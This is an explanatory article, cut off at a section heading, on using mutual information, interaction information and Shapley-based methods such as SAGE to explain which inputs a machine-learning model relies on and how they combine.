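# Using information theory to explain which inputs a machine-learning model relies on and how it combines them

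## Mutual information and the dependence among two inputs and an output

A machine-learning model turns inputs into an output. A credit model takes data such as income, debts and employment and returns a loan decision. An image classifier takes patches of pixels and returns a label. A language model takes tokens, which are pieces of text, and returns a probability for each possible next token. A training procedure derives the rule for turning inputs into an output from examples, without a programmer writing it down. In a large model, this rule is spread over billions of numbers, so even the people who built the model usually cannot tell by inspection which inputs a given output depends on.

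Claude Shannon developed information theory in 1948 for problems of communication. Its basic quantities measure how uncertain one variable is and how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing another. If knowing an input's value makes a model's output easier to guess, the two are statistically dependent, and mutual information measures the strength of that dependence in bits. Calculating it requires only the probabilities of the values, so the relationship can be a straight line, a threshold or some other shape. Dependence does not prove that the model uses the input, because the input may only vary with another one that the model does use. Much of the work in this field is telling these two cases apart.

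Most methods for explaining a model give each input a single importance score, which does not show how the inputs combine. For example, if two thermometer readings both have high scores, they may be interchangeable, in which case the model would lose almost nothing if one went missing, or each may contribute information the other lacks. Low scores are also ambiguous, because an input that is useless alone can be decisive when combined with another, like one of the two keys to a safe-deposit box.

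*Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* (Jakulin and Bratko, 2003) describes the practical problems caused by inputs that work only jointly and by inputs that duplicate each other. Many procedures for growing decision trees or choosing inputs rank each input by its "information gain", which is the mutual information (defined below) between that input and the label. This ranking puts inputs that work only jointly too low, so a procedure that discards low scorers can remove an input before testing it with the partner that makes it useful. It puts duplicates too high because it counts the same information twice. Duplicates also distort a naive Bayes classifier, which treats its inputs as separate pieces of evidence. If one input favours outcome A and another favours outcome B, a second copy of the first input will tilt the classifier towards A, although the copy adds no evidence.

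### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant has both a steady income and a clean credit record. Let X1 = 1 mean a steady income, X2 = 1 a clean record and Y = 1 approval, and suppose the four combinations of X1 and X2 are equally common.

| Steady income (X1) | Clean record (X2) | Probability | Approval (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
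| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

This is the logical function AND. The target, the variable that the inputs carry information about, is here the model's own output. An analyst could also use the true label, in this case whether the applicant repaid, as the target. The formulas would stay the same, but the numbers would describe the applicants and not the model, so an analyst has to state which target each result refers to.

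Entropy is the measure of uncertainty. For a variable Y with probabilities p(y) it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over all values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The bank refuses three applicants in four, so its decision has an entropy of −(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) = 0.811 bits. That is a little less than a coin toss, because someone who always guessed "refused" would usually be right.

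Now let an observer learn whether the applicant has a steady income. If not, the answer is a refusal and no uncertainty remains. If so, the answer hangs on the credit record and a full bit remains. Each case comes up half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty, the conditional entropy H(Y|X1), is 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

I(X1;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X1) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

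By symmetry the credit record alone also gives 0.311 bits. An equivalent formula is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

which compares the actual joint probabilities with those that would hold if the two variables had nothing to do with each other. From this form it follows that mutual information is the same in both directions, that it is never negative, and that it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. It carries no information about the direction of an effect. A perverse bank that approved everyone whom this one refuses, and refused everyone else, would produce the same 0.311 bits.

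The formula can treat several inputs as one combined variable. Income and record together determine the decision, so I(X1,X2;Y) equals the entropy of Y, 0.811 bits. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011) give the same three values for AND in *Multivariate information measures*, a comparison of such quantities written for experimenters. They also point out that the combined value does not separate the contributions of the individual inputs.

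Conditional mutual information goes some way towards separating them. It is the information that one variable gives about another once a third is already known:

I(X2;Y|X1) = H(Y|X1) − H(Y|X1,X2).

Written out in probabilities, it is the previous sum with every term conditioned on X1:

I(X2;Y|X1) = Σ p(x1,x2,y) log₂ [ p(x2,y|x1) / (p(x2|x1) p(y|x1)) ].

In the bank's case it comes to 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. The credit record is thus worth 0.311 bits to someone who knows nothing about the applicant and 0.5 bits to someone who already knows the income. The two steps add up to the total, since 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811, and this holds in general:

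I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y|X1).

This rule, called the chain rule, also shows why any division of the total between the two inputs is awkward. In the bank's case, whichever input is counted first receives 0.311 bits and the other receives 0.5, even though both play the same role in the decision.

### Interaction information

Interaction information sidesteps the order. It compares what the pair gives with the sum of what the inputs give singly:

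I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y).

For AND, this is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. An observer who sees both inputs learns 0.189 bits more about the output than the sum of the two separate scores.

The same quantity has a second form, which looks as if it measured something else. Each mutual information is a combination of entropies, for instance I(X1;Y) = H(X1) + H(Y) − H(X1,Y). Substituting all three into the first form and cancelling leaves

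H(X1,X2) + H(X1,Y) + H(X2,Y) − H(X1) − H(X2) − H(Y) − H(X1,X2,Y).

The expression treats the three variables alike, so any of them can take the place of Y. Grouping the terms differently gives

I(X1;X2|Y) − I(X1;X2),

the amount by which knowing the target changes the dependence between the two inputs. In the bank's case income and record are independent across all applicants, so the second term is zero. Among approved applicants both are always 1 and neither can inform about the other. Refused applicants are another matter. If a refused applicant turns out to have a steady income, the record must be bad. The mutual information between the inputs among the refused is 0.252 bits, the refused make up three quarters of all applicants, and three quarters of 0.252 is 0.189 again.

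The first form suits the question of whether two inputs provide more information together than separately. The second traces the answer to a dependence between the inputs that the output either creates or accounts for. The symmetry also has a drawback, because the value is the same whichever of the three variables is the output.

The literature uses the opposite sign about as often. That convention, called co-information, is I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Y), which for three variables is interaction information multiplied by −1. *Interaction Information*, a documentation page for dit, a Python library of information measures, shows one function returning +1 for the exclusive-or example below and the other returning −1. Both are correct, but readers can't interpret a "negative interaction" unless the paper gives its formula. Here, a positive value means that synergy (information available only from the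 inputs together) outweighs redundancy (information that each input gives on its own).

### Copies, exclusive-or and the cases between

Let Y be a fair bit and let X1 and X2 both be copies of it. Each input alone provides one bit of information about Y, and so does the pair, so the interaction information is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. The second form gives the same result, 0 − 1 = −1, because the inputs share no information once Y is known and one bit when it is not. If both inputs receive high importance scores, those scores don't show that one input could be removed without losing information about Y.

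Exclusive-or is the opposite extreme. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Each input alone gives 0 bits about Y, because the other input is as likely to match it as not. The pair gives 1 bit, so the interaction information is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit. The second form gives the same result. The inputs are independent when Y is unknown, but once Y is known, either input determines the other, which gives 1 − 0 = +1 bit. Any method that scores inputs one at a time by mutual information will give both a score of zero, even though together they determine the output.

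Jakulin and Bratko illustrate negative and positive interactions with everyday examples. Rain and lightning tend to occur together, and storms explain much of that. Someone who already knows there is a storm learns nothing more about lightning from hearing that it is raining, so the interaction is negative. Unemployment and crime are only loosely related, but learning that a person has just bought a sports car makes the two dependent, so the interaction is positive.

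Real data mostly lie between the extremes. Suppose Y is a fair bit and X1 and X2 are two instruments that each read it correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. One reading gives 0.531 bits about Y, and the two together give 0.742. The second instrument therefore adds 0.211 bits to the first, less than the 0.531 it gives alone, so the interaction information is −0.320 bits. The table compares this case with the others.

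| Case | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs copy Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two readings of Y, each 90% reliable | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.742 | −0.320 |
| Y records both of two independent bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One bit of Y is in both inputs, the other is an exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Y = X1 AND X2 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | +0.189 |
| Y = X1 exclusive-or X2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

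Single scores do not distinguish between some of the ways two inputs can combine. In three of the table's rows, both inputs score 1. In one, the inputs are interchangeable; in another, they are independent and both necessary; and in the third, they share one bit and jointly produce another.

### What the sign means

Interaction information can be negative because it is the difference between two non-negative quantities. Mutual information between two variables cannot be negative, since learning one variable cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the other. A value of −0.320 for the two instruments means that the sum of their separate scores exceeds the information they give together by 0.320 bits.

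The second form also limits the values that interaction information can take. Conditional mutual information cannot be negative, so the interaction information cannot fall below −I(X1;X2). If two inputs are independent, their interaction is therefore zero or positive, whatever the target. Two inputs that are independent once the target is known, like the instruments with their unrelated errors, cannot have a positive interaction. These limits are worth checking first because they can determine the sign before anyone computes the full quantity.

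Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two inputs carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, and showed that interaction information equals synergy minus redundancy. A positive value therefore means more synergy than redundancy, but there may still be plenty of redundancy. Because a system can have both, the older reading of it as either synergistic or redundant is wrong. Timme and colleagues note that this reading treats the two as mutually exclusive.

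A value of zero is the easiest to misread, because it can mean either that the inputs contribute separately, as when Y records two independent bits, or that synergy and redundancy are both present and cancel. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) gives an example (fourth row of the table) in which one bit of the target is present identically in both inputs and a second bit is available only from the pair. Its three mutual informations with the target match those of the third row exactly, so an analyst who looked only at how the inputs relate to the target would see no difference. The two rows differ in the dependence between the inputs, which is 1 bit in the fourth row and zero in the third.

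Cancellation can also happen across different situations within one dataset. Jakulin and Bratko construct three variables with values 0, 1 and 2. With probability p, the variables are 0 or 1 and follow exclusive-or; otherwise, all three equal 2. The interaction information is p − h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of the choice between the two regimes. The first term is the synergy within the exclusive-or regime. The second is the information about which regime is in force, which either input provides on its own. At p ≈ 0.773 the two terms are equal and the interaction information is zero, although neither regime looks like an absence of interaction. When such a mixture seems likely, Jakulin and Bratko advise splitting a variable with many values into several yes-or-no variables, or looking at the contributions of particular values.

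The sign of the interaction information depends on the population of inputs as well as on the rule. If the bank used the same AND rule in a town where half the applicants had both a steady income and a clean record and the other half had neither, the two inputs would be copies of each other. Each alone would determine the decision, and the interaction information would drop from +0.189 to −1. *Algebraic Representations of Entropy and Fixed-Sign Information Quantities* (2025) proves that exclusive-or is the only deterministic rule on two inputs that is synergistic for every distribution of those inputs, leaving aside degenerate cases such as a constant output. For every other rule, whether the inputs are synergistic depends on both the rule and the data. Two people with the same model and different test sets can therefore report opposite signs and both be right.

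### From McGill to machine learning

The idea is nearly as old as information theory. In *Multivariate information transmission*, McGill (1954) proposed transmitted information as a simple way to measure and test association in contingency tables with many dimensions. These tables count how often each combination of categories occurs, and according to Jakulin and Bratko, McGill's data came from psychometric experiments. He also related the measure to analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for attributing variation to several factors. He described his three-way quantity as "the gain (or loss) in sample information transmitted between any two of the variables" that comes from knowing the third. McGill's paper usually gets the credit for this quantity, but Jakulin and Bratko report that Henry Quastler had already defined it in biology in 1953 with the opposite sign, so the confusion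 over its sign dates back to these first definitions.

Researchers in other fields later rediscovered the quantity, often without knowing of the earlier work. Physicists used it to study quantum systems and the behaviour of many interacting particles. Neuroscientists used it to study groups of neurons and called it synergy, and ecologists gave it another name. *Information of Interactions in Complex Systems* is largely about the misconceptions that accumulated as authors reinvented McGill's measure and gave it new interpretations. The name "co-information" comes from Anthony Bell, who in 2003 suggested using the measure to separate mixed signals into their components.

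Jakulin and Bratko brought the measure into machine learning by making one of the three variables the label a model has to predict. A positive value then means that a learning method should consider the two inputs together, and a negative value means that one of them may be superfluous. They ranked the interactions by size and drew the largest in interaction graphs, where nodes are inputs and links show synergy or redundancy. They chose McGill's sign convention over the one they found more common in recent papers because of what happens when a fourth variable is added.

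### More than three variables

The definition extends to more inputs one at a time. For three inputs and a target, the four-way interaction is the three-way interaction of X1, X2 and Y when X3 is known, minus the same interaction when X3 is unknown. This extension is natural, but the result is nearly impossible to interpret. Williams and Beer showed why with two very different examples.

The first is three-way parity. The inputs are three independent fair bits, and Y is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Determining Y requires all three inputs, so this is pure synergy. When X3 is known, Y is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2 (or its reverse), and the interaction is +1 bit. When X3 is unknown, X1, X2 and Y are independent, and the interaction is 0. The difference is +1 bit.

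In the second example, all three inputs are copies of Y, which is pure redundancy. With X3 known, nothing remains uncertain, so the interaction is 0. With X3 unknown, X1, X2 and Y are three copies of one bit, so the interaction is −1. The difference, 0 − (−1), is also +1 bit.

With four variables, the measure gives +1 to both complete redundancy (copies) and complete synergy (parity) under either sign convention. With McGill's sign, parity gives +1 for any number of variables, while copies give −1 for an odd number and +1 for an even number. With co-information, copies always give +1 and parity alternates. Jakulin and Bratko preferred McGill's sign because they wanted a pure joint dependence to keep its sign. dit's *Co-Information*, a page in the library's documentation, concludes that co-information cannot measure redundancy or synergy.

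Williams and Beer's decomposition explains the coincidence. The four-variable formula adds the three-way synergy and the three-way redundancy, and subtracts several mixed terms, one of them twice. One mixed term, for example, is the information available either from X1 alone or from X2 and X3 together. A positive total could come from almost any combination of these terms.

The higher-order measure can also miss a synergy. Timme and colleagues take the exclusive-or of X1 and X2 and add a third input, X3, that is unrelated to the other variables. The interaction among the other variables is 1 whether or not X3 is taken into account, so the four-way value is 1 − 1 = 0. The measure captures only interactions that involve every variable in the set, so an analyst who applied it to all the inputs at once and interpreted zero as no interaction would miss the synergy between X1 and X2.

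Other generalisations of mutual information have their own drawbacks. Total correlation, which Satosi Watanabe introduced in 1960, is the sum of the entropies of the single variables minus the entropy of the whole set. It is never negative, but it does not distinguish inputs from output. In another of Timme and colleagues' examples, two inputs always agree and the output never changes. The total correlation is 1 bit, even though the inputs give no information about the output. The redundancy-synergy index of Gal Chechik and colleagues does treat the output separately. It is the information that all the inputs together give about the output, minus the sum of what each input gives alone. The index is +1 for three-way parity and −2 for three copies, as one would hope. But it is also a net figure, so synergy and redundancy can cancel. Suppose Y consists of two bits, one of them the exclusive-or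 of X1 and X2 and the other present in both X3 and X4. The four inputs together give 2 bits about Y and the single scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the index is zero.

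## Choosing whether to explain the data or the model

Every measure in the previous section needs a joint distribution of inputs and target. Someone explaining a trained model has several to choose from, and they answer different questions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index. It varies with waist circumference, so it very probably carries some information about who died, and a new model could learn from it. The existing model cannot use it, because nobody feeds it in. Whether body mass index "matters" therefore depends on which of these questions one has in mind:

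- What do the inputs tell us about the true label?
- What could a model learn if someone trained it afresh on a chosen subset of the inputs?
- What does the model already in use do with the inputs it receives?

The mutual information I(XS;Y) between a chosen set S of inputs and the label Y depends on the dataset, not on any model. The result of retraining a model on those inputs also depends on the learning method, which may not use all of that information. For example, if the label is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, the two bits together provide one full bit of information about it, but a logistic regression on them can do no better than predict a probability of 50% every time.

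In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show when the two answers coincide. They score a set of inputs, XS, by how far it lowers the loss (the penalty for bad predictions) below that of the best constant prediction. Cross-entropy loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With this loss, if the learner finds the best possible function of XS, the reduction is exactly I(XS;Y).

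Retraining is a poor test of which inputs an existing model uses. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the model uses only the left one. If an analyst deletes that column and retrains, the new model uses the right one and loses no accuracy, although the old model would have failed without the left one. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining for this reason in Stochastic Hi-Fi, its method for deployed models. PIDF, the method in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), takes the label as its target, so it explains a dataset rather than a model.

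### Label, predicted class or predicted probability

Most classifiers output a probability for each class. An analyst who wants to explain the model can use as the target either the most probable class or a class drawn at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment from steady income (X1) and a clean credit record (X2), two independent fair bits. Applicants repay exactly when their record is clean, but the model wrongly relies on income.

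| Steady income (X1) | Clean record (X2) | Predicted probability of repayment | Predicted class | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The three possible targets give these values in bits:

| Target | I(X1;target) | I(X2;target) | I(X1,X2;target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted class | 1 | 0 | 1 |
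| Draw from the predicted probabilities | 0.189 | 0.066 | 0.280 |

With the label as target, income scores zero, although the model depends on it heavily. With the predicted class as target, the credit record scores zero because it never moves a prediction across the 50% line, although it changes the predicted probability by 30 percentage points. With the draw as target, the credit record's score is above zero. Scores for the draw are low because it stays uncertain even when both inputs are known, and the missing 0.720 bits are the model's own uncertainty. The class is the right target if the bank acts only on the class, but if the bank sets interest rates by the probability, an analyst who used the class would miss the credit record's effect.

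### An unused input that looks informative

Taking the target from the model does not yet show what the model uses. Let a model output X1, a fair bit, and let X2 equal X1 except that one time in ten it takes the opposite value. The model never reads X2. Even so, an observer who sees X2 can guess the output correctly nine times in ten, and

I(X2;output) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits,

where 0.469 is the entropy of a choice with odds of 90 to 10. Conditioning gives the right answer here:

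I(X2;output|X1) = 0 and I(X1;output|X2) = 0.469.

Once the observer knows X1, X2 adds no information about the output, but X1 still adds some when the observer already knows X2. All the evidence for this comes from the tenth of cases in which the inputs disagree. If they disagreed one time in a thousand, I(X1;output|X2) would be only 0.011 bits, and a small dataset might contain no disagreements.

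If X2 is a perfect copy of X1, both conditional values are zero. A model that uses X1 fits every row as well as a model that uses X2, so collecting more rows does not help show which input a model uses.

These numbers all describe the observational distribution, the joint distribution of the inputs as they occur in the data, including their correlations. To explain the model instead, an analyst can create an interventional distribution by setting or replacing inputs regardless of those correlations. In this example, the analyst draws X1 and X2 as independent fair bits and runs the model on each pair. Then I(X1;output) = 1 and I(X2;output) = 0, whether or not one input was a perfect copy of the other in the data.

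The table compares four models on data in which X2 is a perfect copy of X1. The models give the same output on every case that occurs, so their observational values are the same.

| Model's output | Observational: I(X1), I(X2), interaction | Interventional: I(X1), I(X2), interaction |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| X2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| X1 AND X2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0.311, 0.311, +0.189 |
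| X1 OR X2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0.311, 0.311, +0.189 |

Replacing the two inputs independently of each other distinguishes a model that uses one input from a model that uses both. It does not distinguish AND from OR, because mutual information does not depend on the direction of an effect.

The interventional interactions are all zero or positive, which follows from the second form of interaction information when the inputs are independent. Redundancy that comes from correlated inputs therefore disappears. In the flipped-copy example, replacing the inputs independently raises the interaction information from −0.531 to 0 without changing the model, so the negative value came from the data. Someone who wants to know whether two columns duplicate each other has to look at the observational distribution, because an interventional interaction score can't show it.

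Inputs can still substitute for each other within the model. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* gives the example of a classifier that detects French. It still classifies a long sentence as French if one word is replaced with a word from an English sentence, but not if every word is replaced. OR behaves the same way when both inputs are 1, since either alone makes the output 1. Its interventional interaction is nonetheless +0.189, so a positive sign doesn't guarantee that the model needs both inputs in a given case.

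### The price of intervening

When X2 is a perfect copy of X1, half of the pairs that independent replacement produces never occur in the data. The four models in the table differ only on those pairs. Training did not constrain their outputs there, so the function a model computes may depend on chance differences in its starting point. With real inputs, replacement can combine a very small waist with a very high body mass index, and the model's prediction for that combination may be meaningless.

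How much this matters depends on whether the correlation could break while the model is in use. If X1 and X2 are two sensors, one may fail, and the interventional result then predicts what the model will do. If they are the same weight in kilograms and in pounds, the result describes behaviour that may never occur in use.

MacLeod and colleagues measure how much breaking the correlation changes a model's average output. They take the mean output on the real joint distribution and subtract the mean after independent replacement. In the perfect-copy example, the difference is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for AND, 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 for OR, and zero for the two models that read a single input. The measure generalises covariance and equals it when the model multiplies its two inputs. It is always zero for a linear model, so it detects only changes that come from how a model combines inputs.

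The analyst also has to choose a background distribution, which supplies the replacement values. Different choices can give different results for the same model, all of them correct. If income is a fair bit in the earlier bank example with the AND rule, the information it gives about the decision depends on the replacement credit records. If every replacement is a bad record, the bank refuses everybody and income gives 0 bits. If every replacement is a clean record, income alone determines the decision and gives 1 bit. If the records are drawn at random, half of them clean, income gives 0.311 bits.

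In practice, there are more options. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, lists zeros, default values, blurred pixels, uniform random values and several ways of sampling from the data. An analyst who samples from the data can copy all the replacement values from one randomly chosen row, which preserves the correlations among the replaced inputs but breaks their correlations with the inputs left in place. Drawing each replacement value from a different row breaks both kinds of correlation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this second method makes impossible combinations even more common, yet the analysts in its study rated it the clearest.

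*RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the intervention but discards unrealistic combinations. A second model, trained to recognise these combinations, filters them out, so the explanation may depend on how good that model is. I see no neutral option in this list, and as Aghilar and colleagues point out, the background distribution is therefore part of the definition of what one is measuring. A report of an interventional score is incomplete if it omits that distribution.

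### The dispute over conditional and interventional removal

Researchers who work with Shapley values have argued over the same choice for years. Shapley's 1953 formula divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In a model, the participants are the inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between the output on one case and the average output. Inputs are added one at a time in some order, and each changes the expected output by some amount. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The inputs present at any step form a coalition, and researchers have to define the model's output when the others are absent.

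Lundberg and Lee, whose SHAP software popularised the method in 2017, defined it by conditional removal, which averages the model's output over the values the absent inputs take when the present inputs are as observed. Because this is hard to compute, their software sampled the absent inputs without regard to the present ones, which they justified as an approximation that assumes independent inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the software's sampling procedure is the correct definition and that conditional removal is wrong.

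Their example uses the perfect copy and a model that outputs x1. When both inputs are 1, adding x2 first under conditional removal raises the expected output from its average of 1/2 to 1, because x2 reveals x1. Adding x2 after x1 changes nothing. The Shapley value of x2 is therefore (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4, even though the model ignores it. If the software instead draws absent inputs independently of the present ones, adding x2 never changes the expected output, so its value is 0. With the 10% chance of a flip, conditional removal still gives x2 a value of 0.2.

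Behind the example is a causal argument. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of a person or object in the world from the numbers that somebody feeds into the algorithm. Age may affect income in the world, but overwriting the age field in a database leaves the income field as it was. The numbers cause the output, and no other causal knowledge is necessary. With do() standing for setting a variable by hand,

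E[output | do(XS = xS)] = E[f(xS, Xrest)],

where f is the model and Xrest follows its ordinary joint distribution, without conditioning on xS. This is what the SHAP software computed.

Janzing and colleagues also compared interventional and conditional removal on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphones. They took the true contribution of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and interventional removal came closer to it. This is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues' formulas show that interventional Shapley values for a linear model are exactly that product, so conditional removal could not have come closer. The case for interventional removal therefore rests on the causal argument, which is sufficient when the question is what a deployed model uses.

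According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland defended conditional removal for risk management. They argued that independent replacement tests the model where there are no data and can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large scores.

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, answered that when inputs are correlated, an explanation must be true to either the model or the data, and that the choice depends on the application. In the mortality model, interventional removal gives body mass index a score of zero, while conditional removal gives it a positive share of the importance and lowers the shares of the other inputs. They suggest using conditional removal to detect bias, since a model may depend indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded. They concede that a plain correlation analysis could also find inputs that act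 as proxies for the attribute.

They tested each kind of explanation on a task that seemed to suit it. To test explanations of the model, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value. They then replaced the top inputs with their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change that such a replacement causes, but that is still the change an applicant would want to know about.

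As an example of explaining the data, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of those genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear method that tends to use only one input from a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had left out. Interventional values did about as well when the model was an Elastic Net, a linear method that shares weight among correlated inputs. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the genes may therefore do better to change the model and keep the interventional values.

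*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, which accounts for the way changing one feature in the world can change another. For example, an applicant who moves to a better-paid job may also pay off debts. The method splits a feature's total effect into a direct part and a part that runs through other features. This suits advice to applicants better than overwriting one database field does, but it requires at least partial knowledge of what causes what in the world, which Janzing and colleagues did not need.

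Software has mostly followed Janzing and colleagues. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common packages use interventional removal, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, use it by default. The reasons probably include computational demands as well as principle, because conditional removal requires a conditional distribution for every coalition, and 20 inputs already form more than a million coalitions.

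### SAGE and mutual information

The Shapley values in this dispute divide up a single prediction and are not in bits. Covert and colleagues connect them to mutual information with SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which divides up a model's performance over a whole dataset. The value of a coalition S is the amount by which its inputs reduce the model's average loss,

v(S) = E[loss with no inputs] − E[loss with XS only],

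where conditional removal supplies the prediction from XS. An input's SAGE value is its average contribution to v over all orders.

Suppose the model is optimal, so that it outputs the true probability of each label given the inputs, and the loss is cross-entropy. Averaging out the absent inputs conditionally turns the true probability given all inputs into the true probability given XS. The average loss is then H(Y|XS), and v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y|XS) = I(XS;Y). Adding input i to the coalition contributes I(Xi;Y|XS), so its SAGE value is a weighted average of conditional mutual informations. For two inputs, this is

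SAGE value of X1 = ½ I(X1;Y) + ½ I(X1;Y|X2) = I(X1;Y) + ½ (interaction information).

SAGE averages over the orders in which inputs can be added, so an input's credit doesn't depend on the order chosen for the chain rule. For the AND rule, an input contributes 0.311 bits when added first and 0.5 bits when added second, so SAGE gives each input the average, 0.406 bits.

It also has the problem that an unused input can score above zero. If the true label in the flipped-copy example is X1, the model that outputs X1 is optimal, and the SAGE values are 0.734 for X1 and 0.266 for X2, which the model doesn't use. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and say that it may sometimes be desirable.

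The link with mutual information requires both an optimal model and conditional removal. Real models are not optimal, so their scores only approximate the information in the data. *Explaining by Removing* shows that the model need not be optimal if the loss instead measures how well XS predicts a draw from the model's own output. With conditional removal, v(S) is then the mutual information between XS and that draw, up to a constant. But the software that Covert and colleagues used in their experiments draws absent inputs independently of the present ones, because the conditional distribution is hard to model. They acknowledge that this loses the link. In the flipped-copy example, the software gives X1 a value of 1 and X2 a value of 0, which correctly describes the model. SAGE as usually run is therefore closer to explaining the model, although the theorem is about the data. *Semiparametric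 Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that xplainfi, a newer package, offers both versions.

An analyst who wants an interventional answer in bits can draw every input independently and treat those draws as the dataset. Conditional and interventional removal give the same result when the inputs are independent, so the information measures are exact for that artificial population. They describe the model's behavior on that population, and the objection about unrealistic combinations of inputs still applies in full.

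To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues trained new models on thousands of random subsets of inputs and checked whether each subset's summed SAGE values predicted its model's performance. The correlation was 0.99 on bank marketing data, 0.96 on credit data, 0.86 on breast cancer data and 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. Simpler methods were often nearly as good, and scoring each input on its own did slightly better on the cancer data (0.87). Retraining without one input at a time did far worse on the digits (−0.45), where neighbouring pixels can stand in for any single missing one. These results support SAGE as a guide to what a new model could learn, but they are not evidence about what the deployed model used. Another experiment comes closer to testing that. When the researchers shifted the month by one in the bank marketing test data, giving the deployed model wrong values, the month's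 SAGE value fell sharply.

Even in the ideal case, a SAGE value does not show how inputs combine. Two perfect copies of the label each receive 1 − ½ = 0.5 bits, and two inputs whose exclusive-or is the label each receive 0 + ½ = 0.5 bits. The bank could stop collecting one of the copies without losing any information about the label, but if it stopped collecting one of the exclusive-or inputs, it would lose all of that information.

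## Separating redundant, unique and synergistic information

Interaction information separates copies from exclusive-or inputs, which SAGE values do not, but it can be zero because redundancy and synergy cancel. In the earlier example of such a cancellation, an analyst could still notice the difference by measuring the dependence between the inputs. This measurement does not always reveal a difference. In *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, James and Crutchfield (2016) constructed two systems of three variables that match in every entropy and mutual information, conditional or not, although the variables depend on each other in different ways.

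Let A, B and C be independent fair bits.

| System | X1 | X2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triadic | (A, B) | (A, C) | (A, B xor C) |
| Dyadic | (A, B) | (B, C) | (A, C) |

In the triadic system, all three variables contain A, and the second bit of Y depends on B and C together. In the dyadic system, each pair of variables shares one bit that the third lacks. In both systems, each input alone gives 1 bit about Y, the two inputs together give 2 bits, the inputs give 1 bit about each other, and the interaction information is zero.

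The two systems differ in what remains when an analyst removes an input. In the triadic system, the analyst can still read off A whichever input is missing, but never the exclusive-or. In the dyadic system, removing X2 leaves A and removing X1 leaves C. Either removal leaves 1 bit in both systems, but only in the triadic system is it the same bit each time.

James and Crutchfield computed more than two dozen measures for the dyadic and triadic systems, and only five differed between them. One is the Gács–Körner common information, the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed from each of the three variables alone. It is 1 bit in the triadic system, where that variable is A, and 0 in the dyadic one. They also ran ten standard algorithms for learning Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of direct dependence between variables. Every algorithm returned three unconnected variables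 for both systems.

Partial information decomposition (PID) is another of the five. The version that James and Crutchfield used gives the triadic system one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, and the dyadic system two unique bits, one from each input. These values match how the systems were built, but other versions of PID give the two systems identical values.

### Three equations for four unknowns

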